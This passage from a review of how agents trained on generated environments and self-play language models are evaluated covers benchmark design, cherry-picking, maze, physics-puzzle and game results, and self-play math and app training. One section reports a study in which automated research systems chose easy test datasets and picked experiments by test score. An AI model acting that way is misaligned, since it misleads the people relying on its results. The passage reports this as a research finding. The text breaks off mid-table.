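The study uses one learning algorithm, tests a simplified version of SFL, and doesn't correct its significance tests for the large number of comparisons. These limits would not easily explain a 43-point swing between two methods on the same robot. Anyone choosing a curriculum based on random levels alone could end up with a robot that performs considerably worse on stairs and slopes.

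### How a suite can favour the wrong method

Some curricula start from levels that happen to resemble the test. DR-easy trains at a tenth of full difficulty, which is close to the quarter used in the main random test. The effect shows up when the test is harder. On Barkour, DR-easy ties with Terrain-CL at a quarter of full difficulty, but at half it scores 20.9% and Terrain-CL scores 29.2%. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because plain domain randomisation trains on full-difficulty levels and still wasn't among the best methods on any robot when Gilewicz and colleagues tested on them. The robots probably also learned more from the easy levels.

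Researchers can check for this bias by testing at several difficulties and by giving the random baseline the same starting levels as the curriculum. If the rankings change, part of the original result came from the match between training and test.

Saturated and impossible tasks make different methods look alike. Suppose every method solves 60 tasks out of 100 and none solves another 20. A curriculum that raises success by 10 points on the remaining 20 gains only 2 points overall, which noise could easily hide. A test set has this problem when every method scores near 100% or near zero on many of its tasks. Monette and colleagues left single-agent JaxNav out of their tests because its results were already highly saturated.

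The held-out terrain for the legged robots may also include tasks that don't distinguish the methods. On Go1, no method crossed gaps wider than 2.7 cm at least half the time, and the narrowest trench in the suite is 5 cm wide, though it is shallower than the gaps. If every method fails the trenches, a seventh of the suite is no help in comparing them. For random levels, Gilewicz and colleagues partly address this problem by also reporting success on only the levels that at least one training run solved. But adding a method can change which levels count as solvable.

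Including unsuitable tests can also change which method scores best. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) examined benchmarks that test whether image and text classifiers rely on misleading cues, and separated the valid ones from the invalid ones. The training method GroupDRO had the best average over all the benchmarks, but ReSample had the best average over the valid ones. ReSample then did better on six of nine test datasets. In five of eight cases, choosing the method that scored best on the most similar valid benchmark would have worked better still. An average over many tasks is therefore not always a safer guide than a few tasks that resemble the intended use.

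Narrow coverage is a related problem. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (2018) warns against using too few datasets, unrepresentative ones or overly simple simulations. With only a few task families, strength in one can decide the ranking. SFL leads Terrain-CL by 2.4 points on Barkour's held-out terrain and also handled higher blocks than any other method. Each family counts for a seventh of the score, so a 17-point advantage on blocks alone would produce that lead. Recalculating the ranking with each family left out in turn shows how much it depends on any one family.

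### Choosing tasks after seeing the results

Almost any method can look good if there are enough tasks to choose from. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran thirteen forecasting models on a broad collection of datasets, then looked for the subset that made each model look best. With four datasets, which they describe as typical for the field, 46% of the models could come first and 77% could make the top three. With six, 77% could still make the top three. Going from three datasets to six lowered the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, so a larger suite reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

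*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) makes the same point with a fictional report on a useless method that beats the baseline on all twenty datasets shown. The numbers are real, but the twenty datasets were picked to favor the method. A reader cannot tell from such a report whether the researchers picked the datasets before or after seeing the results. The main warning sign is that a report uses only part of a well-known benchmark without explaining why.

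AI systems that run their own experiments also have to choose test tasks. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, asked two such systems to choose four of twenty artificial datasets for testing a new method. The datasets had meaningless names and five grades of difficulty, which were hidden from the systems. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest grade. Without those scores the figure was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from random choice. The other system mostly took the first four datasets on the list, a poor method but one that doesn't favour easy datasets.

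Both systems also let test scores influence which experiment they would report. Luo and colleagues gave them sets of five experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that experiment before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterward.

These faults are hard to find in a finished paper. A language model checking for four kinds of methodological fault was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it read only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. A dated list of tasks, published before the first run, would be stronger evidence than the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

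### Test authors who share the generator's assumptions

The people who build a generator often write the test as well, and can carry assumptions from one to the other without noticing. In the legged-robot benchmark, every training level surrounds the robot with terrain that starts at the same distance in all directions, and the held-out terrain is radially symmetric too. A held-out staircase is a set of rings around the robot, so the robot never has to line itself up with the steps, find the bottom stair or avoid walking off the side. The suite has new obstacle shapes and sizes, but it can't show whether the robot could manage a staircase in a house.

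Something similar may have affected one of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' results. Most of their 150 hand-made test problems use instructions with a single sequence of steps, because that is what the main training set-up produced. When they trained agents on a broader class of instructions that also allowed alternative routes to the goal, solve rates on the test problems fell by about 35%. They take this as a sign that the more complex training tasks were harder to learn from. That probably explains part of the drop, but the new agents also spent some of their training on branching instructions, which the test seldom used. A test suite with more branching instructions might have shown a smaller drop.

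To check for shared assumptions, the researcher can try to write each test task as a setting of the generator. If every task can be written this way, the suite tests nothing that the generator's designer hadn't already thought of. The researcher can also have someone who has never seen the generator design a few tasks. If the agent does much worse on these than on the original suite, and people find them no harder, the original suite probably tested what the agent had been trained to do.

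### Building a suite

A suite's builders can avoid most of these problems by making the important decisions before they have results to protect. Suppose a system generates terrain for a walking robot that is meant to deliver parcels to people's front doors.

1. Write down the intended use and who decides what counts as success. Here that could mean reaching the door without falling or dropping the parcel, judged by people who deliver parcels. If the system has no intended use, choose several groups of people with different needs and report their tasks separately.
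2. Collect families of tasks from people who haven't seen the generator. Couriers might suggest wet steps, gravel, toys on the path and gates that open inwards. Add borrowed tasks where a suitable benchmark exists. Many different families are worth more than many copies of one.
3. Label each task as inside or outside the generator's space. The robot's generator may offer steps and gravel but have no gates. Keep the gates, and report the two groups separately.
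4. Make each family in several strengths, and check that the tasks are possible. A person steering the robot by remote control could do this, as could an agent trained directly on similar tasks. Test an untrained agent too, in case some tasks need no skill.
5. Adjust the difficulty using the baselines only, on practice versions of the tasks. If the builders drop whatever the new system fails, they are choosing tasks by their results.
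6. Set aside some families for validation, so that developers have something to tune on. The rest form the test. Estimate the standard error from the baseline runs, and add families or training runs if the smallest gain that would matter is too small to detect.
7. Publish the list of tasks, the scoring rule, the comparison methods and the grounds for excluding a task, with a date. If the test itself has to stay secret, publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files.
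8. Draw a separate set of random levels from the generator, including an easy-start control among the comparison methods. Measure the mean and the cross-fitted CVaR on these levels. A robot that does well here and badly on the couriers' tasks has mastered its own terrain without learning to deliver parcels.
9. Run the final test once, and release the result for every task along with the logs. Show the ranking with each family left out in turn.

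A suite becomes a weaker test with repeated use, so its tasks will eventually need replacing, and the new ones need to be chosen with the same care. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* notes that extensions can become unrepresentative when method developers ask for particular datasets. New tasks should therefore come from the couriers again, and the old baselines should run on them before the new system does.

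## Testing agents trained in generated environments

Dennis and colleagues published their maze test in 2020. Results from before 2025 are now dated, and some have not held up, but many of the human-made levels are still in use.

### Mazes

In PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues' method, the teacher builds a maze on a 13 by 13 grid by placing the student, the goal and up to 50 blocks, one at a time. The student sees only a 5 by 5 patch of the maze. The student and a second agent each attempt the maze several times, and the teacher's reward is the second agent's best return minus the student's average. Faster solutions give higher returns, so the teacher gets the most reward by proposing the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the student can't.

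A person designed three of the six layouts in the final test (16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze) to be difficult. Each method had five training runs, and each trained student attempted each layout ten times. PAIRED's students solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. Students trained on random mazes never solved either. When the teacher was trained only to make the student fail, students solved Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved Maze.

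Eighteen per cent of 50 attempts is only nine successes, and all nine could have come from one of the five runs.

In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), Jiang, Dennis and colleagues studied a teacher that selects from random levels instead of designing its own. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates levels at random, stores those where the student's estimated regret is high, and replays them. Their variant, robust PLR, uses new random levels only to estimate regret and trains the student only on stored ones. If half the levels come from storage, the student trains on half as much data as under the original PLR. They reasoned that training on random levels teaches the student skills suited to random clutter instead of improving it on the levels where it is weakest.

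With ten runs per method, robust PLR did significantly better than both domain randomisation and ordinary PLR across all the test mazes combined (p < 0.05). The students had equal numbers of training updates, so the comparison did not count the computation robust PLR used to simulate levels that it scored but did not train on. The robust PLR student had learned, roughly, to follow the wall on its right, which is a general method for getting through mazes, so it had clearly learned more than the particular levels it practised on.

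ACCEL adds small random edits to robust PLR's stored levels. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues tested it on twelve mazes, with five runs per method and 100 attempts per run on each maze. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Training | Labyrinth | Maze | Mean of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 45 | 2 | 39 |
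| Domain randomisation | 45 | 43 | 62 |
| Robust PLR | 55 | 54 | 71 |
| ACCEL, starting from random mazes | 97 | 52 | 88 |
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 86 | 72 | 90 |

Agents trained on random mazes had no successes on Labyrinth or Maze in 2020, but now they did as well as PAIRED's agents on one and far better on the other. Overall, PAIRED's agents scored 23 points lower, although they had about 30,000 training updates and the others had 20,000. Random training probably improved partly because the mazes now had between 0 and 60 blocks, so agents could solve some of them early in training. PAIRED's original advantage over random tasks may have been due in large part to a weak version of the random baseline.

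Parker-Holder and colleagues mark only two differences as significant, the leads of the two ACCEL versions over robust PLR in the overall mean. The scores on single mazes are too noisy for much comparison. ACCEL's 72% on Maze, for example, has a standard error of 24 points. Robust PLR's overall lead over domain randomisation is 9 points with a standard error of about 6, so these five runs aren't enough to establish it, although the ten runs in the 2021 study were.

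Parker-Holder and colleagues also used 16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze to choose the methods' settings, so three of the twelve mazes were not strictly held out. Without those three, ACCEL's mean is 91% and robust PLR's is 72%. ACCEL's lead is almost unchanged, so the overlap seems to have done little harm.

The same agents then tried generated mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than any they had trained on. ACCEL solved 53%, robust PLR solved 25%, and the other methods failed. On mazes of 101 by 101 squares, ACCEL fell to 8% and robust PLR to 4%.

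In a smaller experiment, the agent had to reach a goal without touching lava. On generated levels with ten lava tiles, ACCEL succeeded 49% of the time and the better version of domain randomisation 33%. On a human-designed lava crossing, both succeeded 5% of the time, but it is hard to detect a difference between methods on a level that almost every agent fails.

### Race tracks

All of these mazes use the same kinds of pieces as the training levels. Jiang and colleagues also built a test from 20 copies of Formula One circuits, which their generator cannot produce. The generator draws each closed track as a smooth curve through up to twelve points, and the circuits are too complicated to describe that way. Each method had ten runs of 5 million steps.

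Domain randomisation did moderately well. The car earns reward all along the track, so it can learn from almost any curve. Random tracks also sometimes include hairpins like those on real circuits. Replaying tracks with high estimated regret did significantly better. Robust PLR also beat ordinary PLR (p < 0.001) despite training on half as much data. Jiang's thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), repeats these results.

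PAIRED's teacher designs tracks to maximise regret, but with the regret estimate used here, its curriculum was less useful than random tracks. The teacher exploited the particular strengths of the second agent, which steered the student towards habits that failed even on simple tracks. The teacher's tracks also became less complex over time. Adding replay improved PAIRED significantly (p < 0.001), but it still did worse than domain randomisation.

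Selecting levels clearly helped on these circuits, but a later experiment on them casts some doubt on how much regret contributed to PLR's success. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) used the 20 circuits because the best methods were already close to perfect on four easier tracks. Choosing levels to replay by novelty alone worked much better than choosing them by estimated regret, as robust PLR does, and combining the two set a new best result.

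### The walking course, and the comparison with POET

Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested walking agents on Hardcore, the human-designed course for which Wang and colleagues had reported no scores. They ran each method ten times, with 100 attempts per run. An agent counts as solving the course if it averages 300 points.

| Training | Mean score on Hardcore |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | −47 |
| Domain randomisation | 24 |
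| Robust PLR | 83 |
| ACCEL, starting from the full range of courses | 163 |
| ACCEL, starting from easy courses | 236 |
| Direct training on Hardcore | 239 |

Most studies leave out the comparison in the last row. Agents trained with ACCEL did about as well on Hardcore as an agent trained directly on it, and they could also handle several other kinds of obstacle. They trained for about 2 billion simulated steps, against 1 billion for the direct agent, but almost matching direct training with twice as many steps is still a good result for an indirect curriculum. Hardcore wasn't completely held out, because the researchers had used it to tune the basic walking agent. They did that tuning with domain randomisation, so any bias should have favoured the random baseline.

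Easy starting courses account for 73 of the 153 points by which ACCEL beat robust PLR. The study had no baseline trained on random easy courses, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining lead over random courses came from choosing levels well. In the quadruped benchmark, such a baseline accounted for much of the curricula's advantage.

The comparison with POET is indirect, because Parker-Holder and colleagues considered that POET took too much computation to run. They trained ACCEL in POET's original space of courses and tested it on new courses from POET's hardest category. ACCEL solved 12% of them, and robust PLR solved 1%. The researchers also used published settings to rebuild six courses that POET had solved. ACCEL's mean success rate was 3% or less on five of them and 12% on the sixth.

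POET's agents had an easier task on those six courses because each had to solve one fixed version of a course, while ACCEL's agents met a new random version at every attempt. ACCEL also used less than 0.5% as many simulated steps. Parker-Holder and colleagues conclude that ACCEL produces more generally capable agents. That is likely, since agents from Enhanced POET often failed on one another's courses, but the study doesn't include POET's agents' scores on Hardcore and the other test courses, which would be direct evidence.

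### Kinetix

Matthews and colleagues released Kinetix in 2024 to provide more variety than a maze generator, which can only produce mazes. Kinetix builds two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls all the motors and thrusters in a scene and must make a green shape touch a blue one without letting the green shape touch anything red. The same rule works for scenes as different as a walking robot, a pinball table and a lunar lander.

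The generator adds parts to an empty scene at random. It discards levels that are solved even if the agent does nothing, but it can't detect impossible ones without a lot of computation, and most random levels are either trivial or impossible. The main experiments therefore used SFL, which repeatedly tests the agent on 12,288 random levels and trains it on the 1,024 with the highest learnability, so it doesn't train on impossible levels.

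Matthews and colleagues made 74 test levels by hand and sorted them into small, medium and large by number of parts. Some recreate standard tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, and others, including a catapult, are new. The agent never trains on these levels, but the generator could produce any of them. The researchers trained agents separately for each size, with five runs of 5 billion interactions each.

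On small handmade levels, the agent quickly did better than random actions and learned to solve most of the set. It solved some of the medium handmade levels. On the large ones, it improved slowly and sometimes got worse. Success on a fixed set of 1,000 random levels rose steadily throughout training for every size, so those results alone would not have shown the agent's trouble with large handmade levels.

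Matthews and colleagues suggest that larger random levels are more often impossible, which leaves fewer useful levels to learn from. It may also matter that people design large levels with parts that work together, as in a walking robot, while random assembly rarely produces such coordination.

A further experiment gives some idea of what the agent had learned. The researchers put a movable body in the middle of a scene and the blue target out of reach above it, so the best the agent could do was move the body underneath the target. An agent trained on medium levels did this very well with a car and a body driven by thrusters, but less well with a snake. It did worse with 2,000 randomly assembled bodies than with the hand-designed ones, but still tended to move them towards the target.

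SFL beat domain randomisation at all three sizes. On large human-designed levels, the agent trained by domain randomisation did worse than one taking random actions, even after 5 billion interactions. PLR and ACCEL had done well in mazes, but in preliminary tests on medium and large levels they showed no significant improvement over domain randomisation. A method's success in one generated world is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in another. The result also fits the finding of Rutherford and colleagues that common regret estimates poorly identify what a student can learn from.

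Matthews and colleagues took an agent trained on medium random levels and fine-tuned a separate copy on each of the large handmade levels. For comparison, they also trained new agents on those levels from scratch. The fine-tuned copies usually learned faster and solved more, but on one level full of obstacles the agent trained from scratch learned faster.

The most striking case is Car-Ramp, where a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Moving away reduces the agent's reward, and agents trained from scratch for a billion interactions never reached the target. The pretrained agent reached it in about 5% of attempts without any practice on the level. It could learn from those successes, and after a little fine-tuning it solved the level reliably. Only 2 of the 74 levels showed this pattern, and the Car-Ramp result comes from a single pretrained agent.

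The fine-tuned agents also had 5 billion more interactions than the ones starting from scratch. The comparison shows that practice on generated levels is useful preparation. It can't show that selecting the levels was necessary, because no agent was fine-tuned after practicing on unselected random levels.

### Environments that language models write

OMNI-EPIC, in which a language model writes both the task and its code, has a much larger space of tasks than Kinetix. Faldor and colleagues start it with a few human-written task descriptions. To propose the next task, the system picks a task at random from its archive and shows the language model the most similar tasks, including ones that earlier agents failed. The learner is a simulated R2D2 robot that can drive, turn and jump.

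Faldor and colleagues evaluated OMNI-EPIC on the tasks in its own archive, with no held-out human-made tasks. Such a test would be awkward because each task has its own specialist, so there is no single agent to test. One could match each of several human-written tasks to the most similar archived task, fine-tune that task's specialist on the human-written one, and compare it with a robot trained from scratch. Without a test like this, OMNI-EPIC's results are evidence that language models can keep inventing varied tasks that robots can learn, but not evidence about whether the skills are useful elsewhere.

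*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, from February 2026, measures performance outside the generated tasks. Its system, DiCode, trains one agent to play Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights through the floors of a dungeon. A language model reads the description of an earlier level and the agent's success rates on that level and in the real game, then writes a new variation as code. The variation can change the terrain, the starting equipment, the rules of combat and the goal. One level placed workstations and resources nearby so that the agent could practise making iron armour. Once the agent was good at this, the model wrote a harder version without that help.

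The test used 1,024 Craftax worlds that the agent had never seen. Over eight runs of 2 billion steps each, DiCode's mean score was 48.55. The best baseline, the same kind of agent playing ordinary Craftax in a new world each time, scored 41.59. Domain randomisation, PLR and SFL did no better, although they could vary only the layout of the world. DiCode's agent made iron armour in 47% of games and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%. The best baseline's figures were 15% and 0%.

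The researchers also ran a control in which the language model wrote levels without seeing an earlier level or any information about the agent's performance. Training on these levels led to a score of 41.12, about the same as ordinary practice. The 7.4-point difference has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit came from fitting new levels to what the agent could already do, not simply from what language models know about games, since the same model wrote both sets of levels.

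Other controls help show which parts of DiCode mattered. With its main language model, which has 235 billion parameters, DiCode scored 48.55 on average. The score was 42.82 when the model could choose a goal but not change the world or its rules. Choosing the earlier level at random, instead of by learnability, lowered the average only to 46.44, but success against gnome warriors fell to 0.6%. DiCode also scored lower with smaller language models, averaging 45.88 with 80 billion parameters and 44.38 with 30 billion.

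This is strong evidence about cause but a limited test of transfer. Craftax took up 20% of the agent's training, and the language model received the agent's results there when writing new levels. The test used new worlds but the same game and goals. The step budget also leaves out the computation for running the language model, so the results don't show whether DiCode takes the least computation to reach a given score.

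### Paired tasks and levels

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues wrote 150 problems by hand to test ATLAS, their November 2025 system, which generates both a level and the instruction the agent must follow in it. ATLAS writes its instructions in a formal notation instead of using a language model. Each instruction is a small diagram of states, such as "has reached the ball", with arrows showing which event leads from one state to the next. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the whole instruction and nothing for completing part of it.

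The experiment compared domain randomisation with versions of robust PLR and ACCEL that select levels and instructions together. Each method was run five times, with ten attempts per problem. The agent learned almost nothing under domain randomisation, which drew instructions and levels independently, because only 2.7% of the combinations were solvable. PLR and ACCEL did far better on the hand-designed problems. Both found the few solvable problems and kept them, until nearly all the stored problems were solvable. Their final scores were about the same, though ACCEL improved faster early on.

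Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then changed the generator so that an instruction could mention only objects present in the level. This raised the solvable share to 83.4% and eliminated the curriculum's advantage over domain randomisation. Domain randomisation now scored about 92% on the hand-designed problems, level with PLR and ACCEL, which had gained only 1 to 3 points from the change.

The curriculum could still be the better choice when nobody knows what rule to write, since it reached nearly the same score from a generator whose output was 97% useless. But the second experiment shows that the curriculum in the first was mostly removing impossible problems. There is little sign that it found especially instructive ones among the rest.

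### How far the results support capability and cause

Agents trained only on generated levels have solved unseen, human-designed mazes, race tracks and physics puzzles, which is good evidence of capability within those kinds of task. Results are weakest on the large Kinetix levels, even though the generator could in principle have produced all of them.

There is less evidence that transfer is due to the choice of tasks, because agents trained on random tasks often transfer too. The advantage of chosen tasks over random ones seems to depend on how much a student can learn from the random ones. In ATLAS, the advantage was very large when almost all the random problems were impossible, and it disappeared when most were solvable. In Craftax, where ordinary worlds are already good practice, no method that only chose among worlds beat training in new ones. For the walking robots, many random courses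 were far too hard for a beginner, and ACCEL had a large advantage, though a good part of it came from starting with easy courses.

Most of the random levels in Kinetix were useless, but selecting levels helped only when the selection was based on learnability. A large share of useless levels therefore doesn't guarantee that a teacher will have an advantage. The teacher also needs a measure that identifies which levels are useless to the student.

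Avoiding hopeless tasks helps, especially in a world like Kinetix, where people can't easily identify them in advance. Discovering which skills an agent needs for tasks people care about is a greater achievement. DiCode comes closest to demonstrating that, because its control used the same language model without feedback, but it measured success on a game that was part of the training. A more convincing experiment would keep that control and test both agents on human-made tasks on which neither the agents nor the language model had received feedback.

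## Testing language models that write their own training tasks

In DiCode, a language model writes levels for a separate game-playing agent. A language model can also write training tasks for itself. It writes a task as the proposer and attempts it as the solver, and one or both roles learn from the result. Researchers call this self-play, after the programs that learned Go by playing against themselves.

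The held-out tasks are usually published mathematics and coding benchmarks, which are easy to run but produce scores that are hard to interpret. An agent that learns mazes starts with random weights, so all its abilities must come from that training. A language model has already been pretrained on a large part of the internet, perhaps including the benchmark, and its score can rise because the new training made it better at using what it learned in pretraining.

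### The proposer and solver loop

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to both write and solve tasks, each about a short Python program. Training starts from a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Propose. The model reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new program and an input for it, with instructions to make something different.
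2. Check the task. A Python interpreter runs the program twice. The system discards it if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output completes a set of three: program, input and output.
3. Hide one part. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from a short description and some input-output pairs.
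4. Check the answer. The interpreter runs the code again. Any input that gives the right output counts as correct, and a program has to work on further pairs that the solver has not seen.
5. Update. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer earns one minus the solver's average success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds.

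A task that the solver gets right one time in ten therefore earns the proposer 0.9, and a task it gets right half the time earns 0.5. This reward is the same as regret in the earlier table of levels, except that a task the solver has never solved earns nothing. The proposer earns the most by writing the hardest tasks that the solver can still sometimes solve.

Running code gives reliable answers, but only to questions that code can express. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted ordinary mathematics questions, so they had the solver vote. Their system trains two copies of a model in turn, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger earns

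1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, the system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and the Solver trains to give the majority answer.

Here p measures agreement, not correctness. If six of ten answers share a mistake, the Solver trains on it. The Challenger is also rewarded most for questions that split the Solver's answers, and the majority answer is least likely to be right on those questions.

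Answers can also come from documents. In SPICE, which *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses as a baseline, the challenger draws both its questions and the correct answers from a large collection of texts. This stops the solver from confirming its own errors, but it only works for subjects people have already written about.

### Gains on human benchmarks

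Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three human-designed coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. These are the average scores for two starting models, along with those of other ways of training them:

| Starting model | Further training | Coding | Mathematics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
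| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ: 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen's own instruction tuning | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AceCoder: 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

Absolute Zero trained only on programs but raised mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points, so its training transferred to human-designed tasks of a different kind.

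In the headline comparison, the best Absolute Zero model scored 50.4 and the best model trained on human-curated problems scored 48.6, but the two started from different base models. Among models that started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, the one trained on human-curated problems scored 1.8 points higher than the Absolute Zero model. Among those that started from the Coder model, the self-play model scored well above models trained on curated coding problems, mostly because the coding problems did little to improve mathematics scores. The runs come from different teams with different training recipes, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training tasks.

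Some of the benchmarks are also small. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year, and the AMC set has 40. The model answered each problem once. After training, plain Qwen2.5-7B solved two more problems on the 2024 AIME, three more on the 2025 AIME and six more on the AMC set. Those eleven problems account for nearly half of the 10.9-point gain in mathematics, because each benchmark has equal weight in the average.

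Zhao and colleagues also ran a version that trained only the solver, not the proposer. It scored 45.4, against 46.8 for the full system, so 5.6 points of the full system's 7-point gain over the starting model did not depend on learning to propose better tasks. Showing the proposer its earlier tasks mattered more, since the score fell to 43.8 without them.

R-Zero has a similar baseline, in which the Solver trains on questions from an untrained Challenger. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds. The untrained Challenger's questions raised it to 44.4, according to the project page for *R-Zero*, so most of the gain came after the Challenger began to learn. Qwen3-8B scored 49.2 at the start, 51.9 with the untrained Challenger and 54.7 after three rounds, so about half of its gain came without a trained Challenger. Huang and colleagues give no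 spread across training runs for these scores. Repeated runs would be useful, because two out of three majority-vote runs in *Phantom Gains* left the model worse than before.

Both systems also improved models outside the Qwen family, but by less. Absolute Zero raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 16.0 to 19.2. R-Zero raised the mathematics scores of two models derived from Llama by 2.7 and 2.1 points.

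### More rounds

A system that writes its own tasks should be able to go on improving for as long as someone pays for the computation. R-Zero's models did not. These are their average mathematics scores:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

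Most of the improvement came in the first round, and scores later fell but stayed well above their starting level. Larger models' scores began to fall later. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-8B when the system chose questions with no guidance. Its score peaked at 69.5 in round 3 and fell to 68.0 by round 7.

Wrong labels are probably part of the reason. Wei and colleagues had people verify the answers to 200 generated questions from each round and compared them with the majority-vote labels. The labels were correct for 83% of questions in round 1 and 65% in round 5. By round 5, the Solver would have been training on wrong answers to about a third of such questions.

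R-Zero's questions also got worse. Yu and colleagues found that the variety of word pairs in them fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. Variety then rose again, but only because the questions were getting much longer. A longer question contains more distinct word pairs and is harder to answer, so scores for variety and difficulty can both rise without the questions getting any better.

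Wei and colleagues delayed the decline with DiagEvo, a system that keeps a record of its mistakes. A second language model compares a failed answer with one that matched the majority and writes down where the reasoning went wrong, such as failing to check that a solution is allowed. The challenger then writes questions that target the most frequent errors. DiagEvo also discards questions on which the two most popular answers have similar shares of the vote. Qwen3-8B's mathematics score rose to 72.3 in round 5, then fell to 71.4 by round 7.

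Choosing when to stop training can leak information from the test into training. R-Zero's main results come from the end of round 3, which is also when the 4B model scored highest on the benchmarks. DiagEvo chooses its stopping point using 600 separate human-written questions. This is better practice, but it means that human-written tasks influence a system that otherwise writes its own.

### Putting human material back

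If self-play drifts because nothing outside the model corrects it, a little human data might prevent the drift. Yu and colleagues tested this with R-Few, a modified R-Zero. They sampled 1% or 5% (roughly 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of a collection of 232,000 questions with answers mined from the web. The challenger gets between zero and five of these examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions that it currently gets right 30% to 70% of the time.

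These are average scores over nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and four in general reasoning:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, all 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

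R-Few's questions kept a steady length and variety throughout training, and both versions scored higher than R-Zero. On the 8B model, the 5% version scored slightly higher than General-Reasoner, but that lead depends on the AMC, where R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. Without the AMC, the averages are 54.8 and 54.9, so it is safer to say that the two performed about equally. That is still a good result for R-Few, because General-Reasoner used twenty times as many human examples.

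It is less clear why R-Few works. The human examples both guide the challenger and serve as training questions for the solver. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the 11,600 examples alone, which would show how much the generated questions add. Wei and colleagues list a score of 53.9 for SPICE on Qwen3-8B, 1.5 points below the one in the table. Differences of a point or two between methods in this literature can easily come from how the models were evaluated.

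Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that human examples widen the range of tasks. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, they had language models write 1,000 requests under each of several conditions and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. With no examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12 kinds, the most of any model they tested. Drawing examples from a whole dataset of human requests raised the figure to 29.

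### Learning to use apps

Questions with a single short answer are a small part of what people want from language models. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to longer jobs, such as finding information in one app and acting on it in another. One of its tests is AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with tasks that people designed. Making the tasks and checks took about five months of human work.

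In Explorer-Zero, the proposer explores the apps, announces a task, and then carries it out. The system saves the state of the apps when the proposer finishes and at any steps the proposer marks as subtasks. The solver starts from the same initial state, sees only the task description, and succeeds if it produces the same changes. No vote is needed, and the proposer has already shown that the task is possible.

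A solver that fails can still earn credit for subtasks, which matters when the tasks are hard. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, so it learns nothing when they all score the same. With success probability p and G attempts, the chance of this under all-or-nothing scoring is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If the solver completes a task 5% of the time, eight attempts at it will all fail about 66% of the time. Giving credit for subtasks lets the method distinguish between those failed attempts.

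These are success rates on the human-designed test tasks, in per cent:

| Training | AppWorld, 30B model | ALFWorld, 4B model | ScienceWorld, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 17.1 | 7.0 |
| None, but four human demonstrations in the prompt | 31.1 | 30.7 | 18.5 |
| R-Zero, adapted to apps | 47.3 | 24.3 | 24.8 |
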